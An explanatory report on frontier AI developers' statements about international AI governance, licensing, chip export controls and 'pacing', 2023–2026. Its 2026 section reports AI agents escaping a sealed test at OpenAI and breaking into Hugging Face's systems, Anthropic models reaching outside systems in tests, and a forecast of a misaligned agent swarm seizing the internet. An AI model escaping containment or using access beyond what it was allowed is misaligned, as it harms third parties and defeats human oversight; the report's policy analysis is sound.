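# What frontier AI developers say about international AI governance, and how far it can guide policy

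## The developers, the policy tools and what has been said since 2023

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2023 their leaders have often told governments publicly how the world should oversee what they build. They have proposed international inspectorates, licences for the most powerful models, limits on chip sales to China and, in 2026, a slower pace of development. The companies see their models months before anyone else does, so policymakers have good reason to listen to them. But policymakers also have reason to be cautious, because almost any AI rule would cost some of these companies money and give others an advantage.

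### The companies

Few companies develop frontier AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, treats OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest laboratories. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs, is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk. Meta also trains models near the frontier, and Microsoft and Amazon build their own while renting computing power to others. Leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which release many of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

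Two other companies come up often in these debates. Nvidia designs most of the chips the others use to train their models, so rules on chip sales affect its revenue. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models.

### The policy tools

Licensing means that a company may train or release a model only with an authority's permission. Developers can normally go ahead until somebody shows that their product does harm, but a licence requirement makes them satisfy the authority first. If only release requires a licence, the company can still build the model and use it internally, whereas a licence to train applies before the model exists.

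A licensing rule has to define which models it covers. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of computing power used in training above which the rule applies. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just above the threshold of 10²⁶ in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator can work out training compute before training begins, whereas tests of a finished model have to wait until afterwards. But as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a threshold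 that covered every dangerous model one year may miss some the next.

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to certain countries. The United States imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened them several times since. They can work because the supply chain depends on a few firms. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the most advanced lithography machines. Unlike the other tools on this list, export controls do not need the target country's agreement. This makes them very attractive, but imposing limits on China without its agreement also makes it harder to persuade China to sign a treaty.

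A treaty would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying without having to trust them. This is hard for AI because a trained model is a file that people can copy in secret. Chips and data centres are easier to monitor because they are large, expensive and use a lot of electricity. For checks inside a company, developers now most often discuss embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this the key step for checking any promise to slow down and cites as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Under his plan, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product.

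Amodei's essay also made "pacing" a central term in the debate. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. Its main target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems.

### Four institutions that developers cite as models

Proposals for a new authority usually compare it to an existing one, which can mislead because the four most often cited have very different powers.

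- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material in countries that have accepted its safeguards, and it can report a violator to the UN Security Council, but it cannot itself forbid a reactor or punish a cheat.
- The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and it can ground a fleet that is already flying.
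- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by the US brokerage firms it oversees, that writes rules and can fine or expel its members under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.
- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools its member states' money to run machines that none of them would build alone, and it has no authority over physics done anywhere else.

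A company that asks for "an IAEA for AI", as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023, is asking for inspectors whose power depends on what governments do with their reports. Inspections did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and going on to test nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a comparison with aircraft regulation, which implies a much stronger system in which a government can refuse approval. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he wrote in June 2026, gives the fullest version of this comparison. But the FAA is a national agency, and its certificates are valid abroad only because other countries choose to recognise them.

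FINRA is the easiest of the four to misread, because industry pays for it and it looks like self-regulation. Its power to expel a firm matters only because federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to belong. A standards body for AI, which would set tests and practices for models, could copy FINRA's funding and its staff of industry specialists, but without a similar law, a developer who disliked a ruling could leave.

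### How far each kind of statement binds its author

The companies speak in several forms, and the form affects how much weight the words can bear.

Essays are the least binding form of statement. Amodei can revise his views next month without legal consequence, and critics can respond only by quoting what he wrote before. But an essay can still contain a promise. In September he wrote that Anthropic was committing to embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did, and readers can check later whether it followed through.

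Testimony carries more risk for the speaker, because knowingly lying to a congressional committee about something material is a crime. The risk covers only matters of fact, so a witness can recommend a licensing agency and then lobby against one without committing a crime. Speakers who lie to the UN Security Council face no such penalty.

Companies also submit comments when a government agency consults the public on a planned policy. These consultation filings are often more informative than essays, because policy staff write them to get something specific from officials who can grant it. However, far fewer people read them, and a company can still change its position after filing.

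Signed pledges are less binding than they look. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four recommended practices: internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several signatories already did some of this. President Trump described the one-page document as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

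Securities filings are the form of statement with real legal consequences, because investors who lose money can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the prospectus for a share sale. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The legal danger lies mostly in leaving a risk out, so lawyers include every risk they can think of, and the warning doesn't show that Anthropic was more candid here than elsewhere. But the filing does rule out the reading that the company talks about catastrophe only to impress the public and tells investors a calmer story.

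A law can also change how binding a document is. A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks were voluntary for years, but SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one, with civil penalties for breaches.

### From the pause letter to national competition, 2023–2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. That May, all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the difference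 in who signed may be because the letter called for a sacrifice by a fixed date, while the statement didn't call on anyone in particular to act.

Amodei gives a different reason in his September 2026 essay. He writes that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anybody, and researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

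Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

US policy changed in 2025. In January Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. When the White House asked for comments on a national AI plan that spring, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filed responses that emphasised keeping America's lead. The administration titled the finished plan "Winning the Race". Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* records that American officials at the UN that September opposed any centralised international authority over AI and preferred to work with like-minded countries. Other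 governments continued to pursue international governance. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) describes a series of meetings that same month on closer international scrutiny of the technology, and the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Amodei. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to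 build those tools.

In July 2026 the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, though many people took the request to be broader. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, added a personal comment that the idea works only if countries do it internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

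An example of what worried them came the same month, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a sealed environment during an internal test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during similar tests. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei nonetheless gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is that progress gets faster when AI builds AI. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

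He published that view on Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology. According to Berkowitz's timeline, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and Musk quoted it an hour later, writing "Dario is right". Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details "need working through". Berkowitz also says Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

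These endorsements involve different commitments. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis, in their posts that day, only endorsed an argument. Nobody said what rate of progress would be slow enough. The timing was also convenient, with the midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanting to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

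Ten days later, on 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council the next day and called for the cooperation he had refused. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman proposed common standards for testing models and assessing risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Altman also said OpenAI had slowed down alone in the past and would do so again. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much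 as safety required, but that the problem was bigger than any one company. Both companies had released new models within the previous week or so.

Replying in the chamber, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for the licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He granted that many people see the warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the behaviour on which the warnings were based.

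The United States again rejected international controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Both countries can veto Council resolutions, so a binding one was out of reach whatever the executives said. The Council has so far held debates and issued statements on AI, as NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) recounts. Despite rejecting international controls, the White House took steps that same month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauds this move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November essay outlining legislation for frontier AI.

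### Three senses in which a statement can guide policy

A policymaker who reads Amodei's September essay can take three different things from it.

The claim that a swarm of agents could seize the internet within a year is evidence about the technology, and Amodei is in a position to know more than most. Independent measurement, such as the work of outside evaluators or Hugging Face's record of what the agents did to its systems, can test whether the claim is roughly right.

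It is also a forecast of the company's conduct. Amodei says that Anthropic will give evaluators access and slow down when safety requires it. Expertise in AI is little help in judging whether it will. It is more useful to ask what the company would give up by keeping the promise, who would notice a breach, and how well the company kept earlier promises.

It is also advice on what the law should be. The author's motives are a reason to examine closely who would gain from the proposal, but they are not enough to judge whether it is good, since a rule that suits Anthropic might also suit the public.

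Sacks's dare bears on only one of these. If the companies failed to slow down, that would be a strong reason to distrust their predictions about their own behaviour. Congress would learn nothing from it about whether the swarm was a real danger, and very little about whether to require a licence.

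## OpenAI: a US-led international body that could slow development

OpenAI published its first ideas on limiting frontier development in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, shortly before it released GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that works at human level across many fields. OpenAI wrote that developers should accept independent audits before releasing new systems, and that there should be public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. At some point, it added, developers might also need outside review before starting to train a system, and the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increase training compute. Most of OpenAI's later proposals build on these ideas, but its position on who would enforce them has changed several times.

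### May 2023: a licensing agency and an inspectorate

In Senate testimony on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI project above a set level of capability and could revoke those licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He wanted the United States to act first but said that "to be effective we do need something global", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

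Altman's written testimony was softer than what he said aloud at the hearing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to "consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration is the weaker option because a company only has to tell an authority about a model, without waiting for permission. People who cite the hearing as proof that OpenAI wanted licensing are right about Altman's spoken remarks, but in writing he left room for registration instead.

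Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). By superintelligence they meant systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed them.

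The three men compared this authority to the IAEA, but the one they described would be stronger because it could limit the use of a finished model.

They treated slowing down as a separate matter. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing developers would join, or the developers could agree, with the new body's backing, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They did not suggest a rate, and choosing one would be hard. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, a constant yearly gain in capability requires multiplying those resources by a constant factor every year, so even a strictly enforced cap would let data centres keep growing exponentially.

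Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not face licences or audits, which the essay calls burdensome. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting some of its likely rules, which individual countries could then impose. The essay does not specify which countries would join or what would happen if one of them refused to admit inspectors, and it does not mention China.

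### 2025: competition with China and voluntary rules

By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for something very different. In the company's filing on the White House's AI plan, Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, proposed that a federal office work with developers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would get preemption, meaning federal law would shield them from state rules on frontier model security. He argued that states can enforce such rules more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the rules would slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors.

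Lehane also sorted countries into three tiers for export controls. He put China and a few countries aligned with it in the bottom tier, which would have no access to what he called democratic AI systems. He wanted US officials to represent American companies' interests in the international bodies that set safety and security standards.

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he called prior government approval of models "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Two years earlier, he had told senators "I would form a new agency" to grant that approval. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes the proposals he rejected slightly more broadly, as requiring developers to vet their systems before release.

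Senator Maria Cantwell then asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with no licensing power, to set AI standards. The executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes. "I don't think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." He agreed with another senator that regulation should be based on risk, and he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

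In his written testimony that day, Altman proposed neither a licence nor an international body. He forecast that OpenAI would reach AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He was therefore asking for less oversight than in 2023 while telling Congress that AGI was close.

Later that year, the company partly returned to its earlier position. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposed that frontier laboratories agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race, much as builders came to follow fire codes.

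### February to July 2026: the international body returns

In February 2026 Altman revived the original comparison at the AI summit in New Delhi, calling for something like the IAEA. The comparison suggests inspections but leaves open who would belong and whether the inspectors could halt anything. Lehane gave a partial answer in May, when he backed a US-led body with China as a member.

Fourteen months earlier, Lehane had put China in the tier with no access to American systems. The two positions are compatible, because a government can inspect a rival's laboratories while refusing to sell it chips. In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites while Western export controls on technology stayed in force. But China would have to accept inspections from a body led by the country restricting its supply of chips, and it would presumably want something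 in return.

On 3 June OpenAI published a policy agenda that was mostly about domestic law (OpenAI, 2026). The company wanted Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models. A federal framework would then override state laws on the same risks. Internationally, OpenAI supported a leading US role in setting common standards. It listed international governance bodies among "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin to consider. These bodies would help countries coordinate on risks, safeguards and security incidents, but the agenda did not propose giving them power to issue orders to developers.

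In a bolder memo five days later, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. They argued that individual restraint would not be enough because companies and countries find the incentives of competition hard to escape. But they did not say who would decide when slowing was needed, what evidence would count, or what would happen to a company that carried on regardless.

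In the same memo, Altman and Pachocki named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals and expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* called the combination somewhat awkward. Their answer was that aligning powerful systems is itself a hard research problem that people will need AI's help to solve. That is a reason to build AI researchers, but it does not show that the safety work will finish first, since the same systems can speed up work on capabilities.

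Altman described the institution more fully in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, proposing "a US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He cited global aviation safety rules and international financial standards as precedents.

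The forum would therefore reward members with access, whereas the authority proposed in 2023 would have inspected them and restricted what they deployed. Access would appeal to a country that has no frontier developer and wants American models. It would appeal much less to China, which has its own, and it would give the forum little influence over OpenAI, which already has the technology. To govern the American laboratories, the forum would need the US government to enforce its decisions on them. If China did join and follow the rules, Altman's terms would seem to entitle it to the systems that Lehane proposed withholding from it in his 2025 filing.

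### September 2026: safety bars and common standards

Pachocki made the most direct case for slowing down in an essay of 6 September, three days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. He wrote that he currently believed "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He wanted the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared thresholds existed.

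On the same day, OpenAI published measurements that show how hard it is to slow down, even for a developer that wants to. On 7 August, it had moved Astra into more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction may still have made Astra safer, which was its purpose. But an international body that wanted to slow the whole field would have to limit a company's total compute, or what the company used it for, because limits on a single model would mostly shift the work to other models.

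Three days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs set out the company's policy in terms he had avoided in 2025. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, and for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that a developer should put safety first if it could not meet a shared safety bar without slowing the growth of capabilities, and that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it could be done safely.

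OpenAI issued its standards proposal on 22 September, the day before Altman addressed the Security Council. Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts To Develop Technical Standards* (2026) describes the proposal as a call for American leadership. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* had already argued that the United States needs strong national standards before it can lead on international ones.

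At the Council, Altman added that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. He also said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He probably meant that no company should decide for itself that a small chance of catastrophe is worth taking. Taken literally, his statement would forbid almost any frontier training, since nobody can show that the risk is zero.

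Like a training licence, his test puts the burden of proof on the developer before training begins, but a licence comes with an authority that can reject the developer's case. None of the measures Altman proposed at the Council, as Stanciuc reports them, would stop a company whose case was weak. He proposed common standards, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He added that the standards should not lock in established companies and should support developers of both open and closed models.

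The main versions compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What it could require | When development would slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, May 2023 | Every project above a threshold | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment | When capability grew faster than an agreed yearly rate |
| Memo, June 2026 | The "leading AI efforts" | No specific powers | "When needed" for safety to keep pace |
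| *Financial Times* article, July 2026 | Governments, experts and others, under US leadership | Compliance with standards in return for access | When commercial pressure led to unsafe racing |
| Lehane's essay, September 2026 | The frontier laboratories, under compatible national rules | Testing, independent assessment, incident reports | When a developer could not meet a shared safety bar |
| UN address, September 2026 | Countries that adopt common standards | Comparable tests and rapid incident reports | When a developer could not show that a model would stay under control |

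### Why the position moved

OpenAI has consistently wanted the rules to apply narrowly. In 2023 it wanted them to cover only projects above a high threshold, and in September 2026 Lehane wanted to limit them to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". In both years OpenAI expected the United States to go first.

OpenAI has changed its position on mandatory rules twice. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, the company wanted voluntary cooperation in 2025, and by September 2026 it wanted mandatory rules again. The 2026 rules would require testing, independent assessment and reporting, but neither Lehane's essay nor the June agenda proposes licensing again. OpenAI has also become more willing to discuss stopping development. In 2023 its leaders wrote that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Lehane now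 wants governments to agree on when development should "slow or stop", though he means a halt that lasts until developers meet a safety standard.

OpenAI says its positions change because it learns and adapts. It lists adaptability among its principles, and Lehane wrote that it now supports some state bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". This reasonably explains the shift from 2025 to 2026, a period in which OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems. It cannot explain the earlier shift, because OpenAI became less willing to accept oversight between 2023 and 2025 even though capabilities also rose in those years.

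The company made that change for a different reason, competition from China. Lehane's 2025 filing cited the release of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as evidence that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. A licence that binds only American companies does put them at a greater disadvantage when a rival is close behind. But that is also an argument for an international body, which could bind the rival too. Altman did not propose one in his written testimony that May.

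Critics explain Altman's change of message more simply. Tech Brew noted that a different party was in power by then. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford on the reversal and gives as the main guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

That explains 2025 well, but the autumn of 2026 only in part. By then voters and many members of Congress wanted action, so asking for rules was popular again. But Altman argued for international standards at the UN a day after Trump had rejected global regulation there, which is hard to explain if he was only telling the administration what it wanted to hear. He did keep the proposal US-led, and this White House can accept standards much more easily than an inspectorate.

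In April 2026 critics made the harsher charge of "regulatory nihilism", in effect accusing OpenAI of using ambitious policy ideas to hide a wish for no binding rules at all. OpenAI's later support for compulsory federal testing is evidence against this, as is its endorsement in September of four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors. But both came after the accusation and concern domestic law. The charge is still somewhat persuasive when applied to OpenAI's international proposals, because its later plans omit the powers it described in 2023.

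### The case for the body OpenAI wants

Whatever OpenAI's motives, there is a serious argument for its proposal. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a competitor that does not, and the world is no safer if a less careful company takes the lead. National rules solve this problem within a country but not between countries. Governments therefore need some shared arrangement if they want all developers to slow down at once. They have to set it up before an emergency, because they could not negotiate inspection rights in a week.

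The narrow scope makes such an arrangement more practical. Inspectors could focus on a few large data centres instead of watching every programmer. Countries that disagree about free speech or privacy could still cooperate, because the body would deal only with catastrophic risks. American leadership would also help, because the United States has jurisdiction over several leading developers and the main chip designer, and could impose much of the regime through its own laws before anybody signed a treaty.

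That last point also shows the plan's greatest weakness. Other governments would have to believe that a US-led body would slow American companies as readily as foreign ones, even if the United States lost its lead as a result. A body with the powers OpenAI described in 2023 could earn that trust by publicly restricting an American model. Earning it would be much harder for a forum that hands out access to American technology. For now, the US government, which is supposed to lead the forum, has said it does not want global regulation.

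## Anthropic: a coalition of democracies, chip controls and a conditional slowdown

Anthropic wants democracies to organise among themselves first, limit China's access to advanced chips, and negotiate while they are ahead. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, have proposed an international body that China could join. Anthropic's position has been much steadier than OpenAI's, as its leaders have argued for it since at least 2024. In 2026 Amodei also began asking democracies to slow down, which means restraining their own companies as well as their rivals.

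### The argument for a coalition

The argument begins with Amodei's forecast that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines what a government could do with 100 million of these geniuses. It could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence, and still have 60 million left. He thinks a nation three years behind such a rival could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

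He also worries about repression. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everybody else, and some of those people refuse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that powerful AI may let dictators do without human enforcers. It singles out the Chinese Communist Party because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier. Who gets powerful AI first matters a great deal if it determines which countries are strong and could also make a dictatorship permanent.

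Amodei has proposed much the same remedy since October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI, he recommended that an "entente" of democracies secure its supply of chips and block or delay its adversaries' access to them. The entente would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The aim was for even its adversaries to eventually prefer joining to competing.

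His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended the chip part of this plan. Amodei disputed the common conclusion that the controls had failed because DeepSeek had just released a strong model that it had trained cheaply. He argued that developers use efficiency gains to make models smarter, so they still want as many chips as they can get. He expected AI that surpassed almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might take the lead, and might keep it because AI would help them build better AI.

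After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic also said that the need for democracies to keep the lead in AI should be a central subject of the next summit, among others. In December, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that the American lead depended on energy, talent and, above all, compute.

The *2028* paper of May 2026 describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does nothing, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The loopholes include chip smuggling and rented computing power, since American law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. Anthropic also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model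 on the outputs of another developer's model. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

### What members would do for each other

In June 2026 Amodei gave the coalition six goals.

- Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries.
- They would adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse.
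- They would spread AI's benefits among themselves, for example by aligning how they approve medicines.
- They would defend each other with AI, and against adversaries' AI, by jointly securing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power.
- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home.
- They would help each other through crises of employment that AI causes, since such crises can spread across borders.

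The coalition would start with democracies that already agree and admit other countries as they meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. Each member would keep full control over its own affairs, and he proposes no inspectorate or central authority. This makes the coalition easier to set up than the body OpenAI described in 2023, but its members would have no formal way to restrain the strongest among them.

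The goal on repression could cause trouble sooner than Amodei suggests. The safeguards he has in mind include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically and an end to government purchases of bulk personal data from private companies. He says current American law permits those purchases. The United States would therefore fall short of the coalition's standards until Congress changed the law, and other members might reasonably ask why they should meet them when the leading member did not.

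Critics have also attacked the reasoning behind the coalition. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI, since the country with the best model and the highest benchmark scores might still have fewer robots, factories and drones than another. Anthropic partly concedes this in its May paper, which treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate areas of competition and warns that a country with slightly weaker models could win by using them faster. This makes the number of months by which a country's models lead, the measure Anthropic mostly uses, a poor measure of power.

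Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his assumption that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. This criticism is only partly right, because Amodei considers both cases. He argues that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and that, if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily. On this view, a Chinese lead would be dangerous either way. An American lead would also be dangerous if American companies lost control of their own systems, the problem Amodei turned to in September.

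The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a different objection, that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, governance must also cover countries outside the coalition. It proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification and that a body with broader legitimacy have the power to restrict dangerous systems. The objection is strongest for biological risks, since a pathogen designed with a non-member's model would also spread in member countries. However, a UN body would need the cooperation of an American government that has rejected global regulation, whereas a few allies could align their laws without waiting for anyone else.

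### From transparency to a power to block models

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly asked governments for disclosure rules. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to publish their safety procedures or report serious incidents. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could have imposed pointless work and still missed the real risks. He writes that with Anthropic's own safety framework, requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the effort of complying, while some of the biggest risks were not covered. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own framework.

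In June 2026 Amodei decided that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding rules. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified outside body would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A government agency could do the testing itself, or authorise and inspect competing private evaluators. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly. Because the power to block products could be abused, Amodei would limit it to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism.

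Claude Mythos Preview was his main evidence for acting now. Anthropic had given this model to selected partners in April, and it could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. He also saw a political opening, because the public had turned against unregulated AI and policymakers were unusually willing to act. Congress can take years to pass a law, and he thought AI might reach the "country of geniuses" in one or two years.

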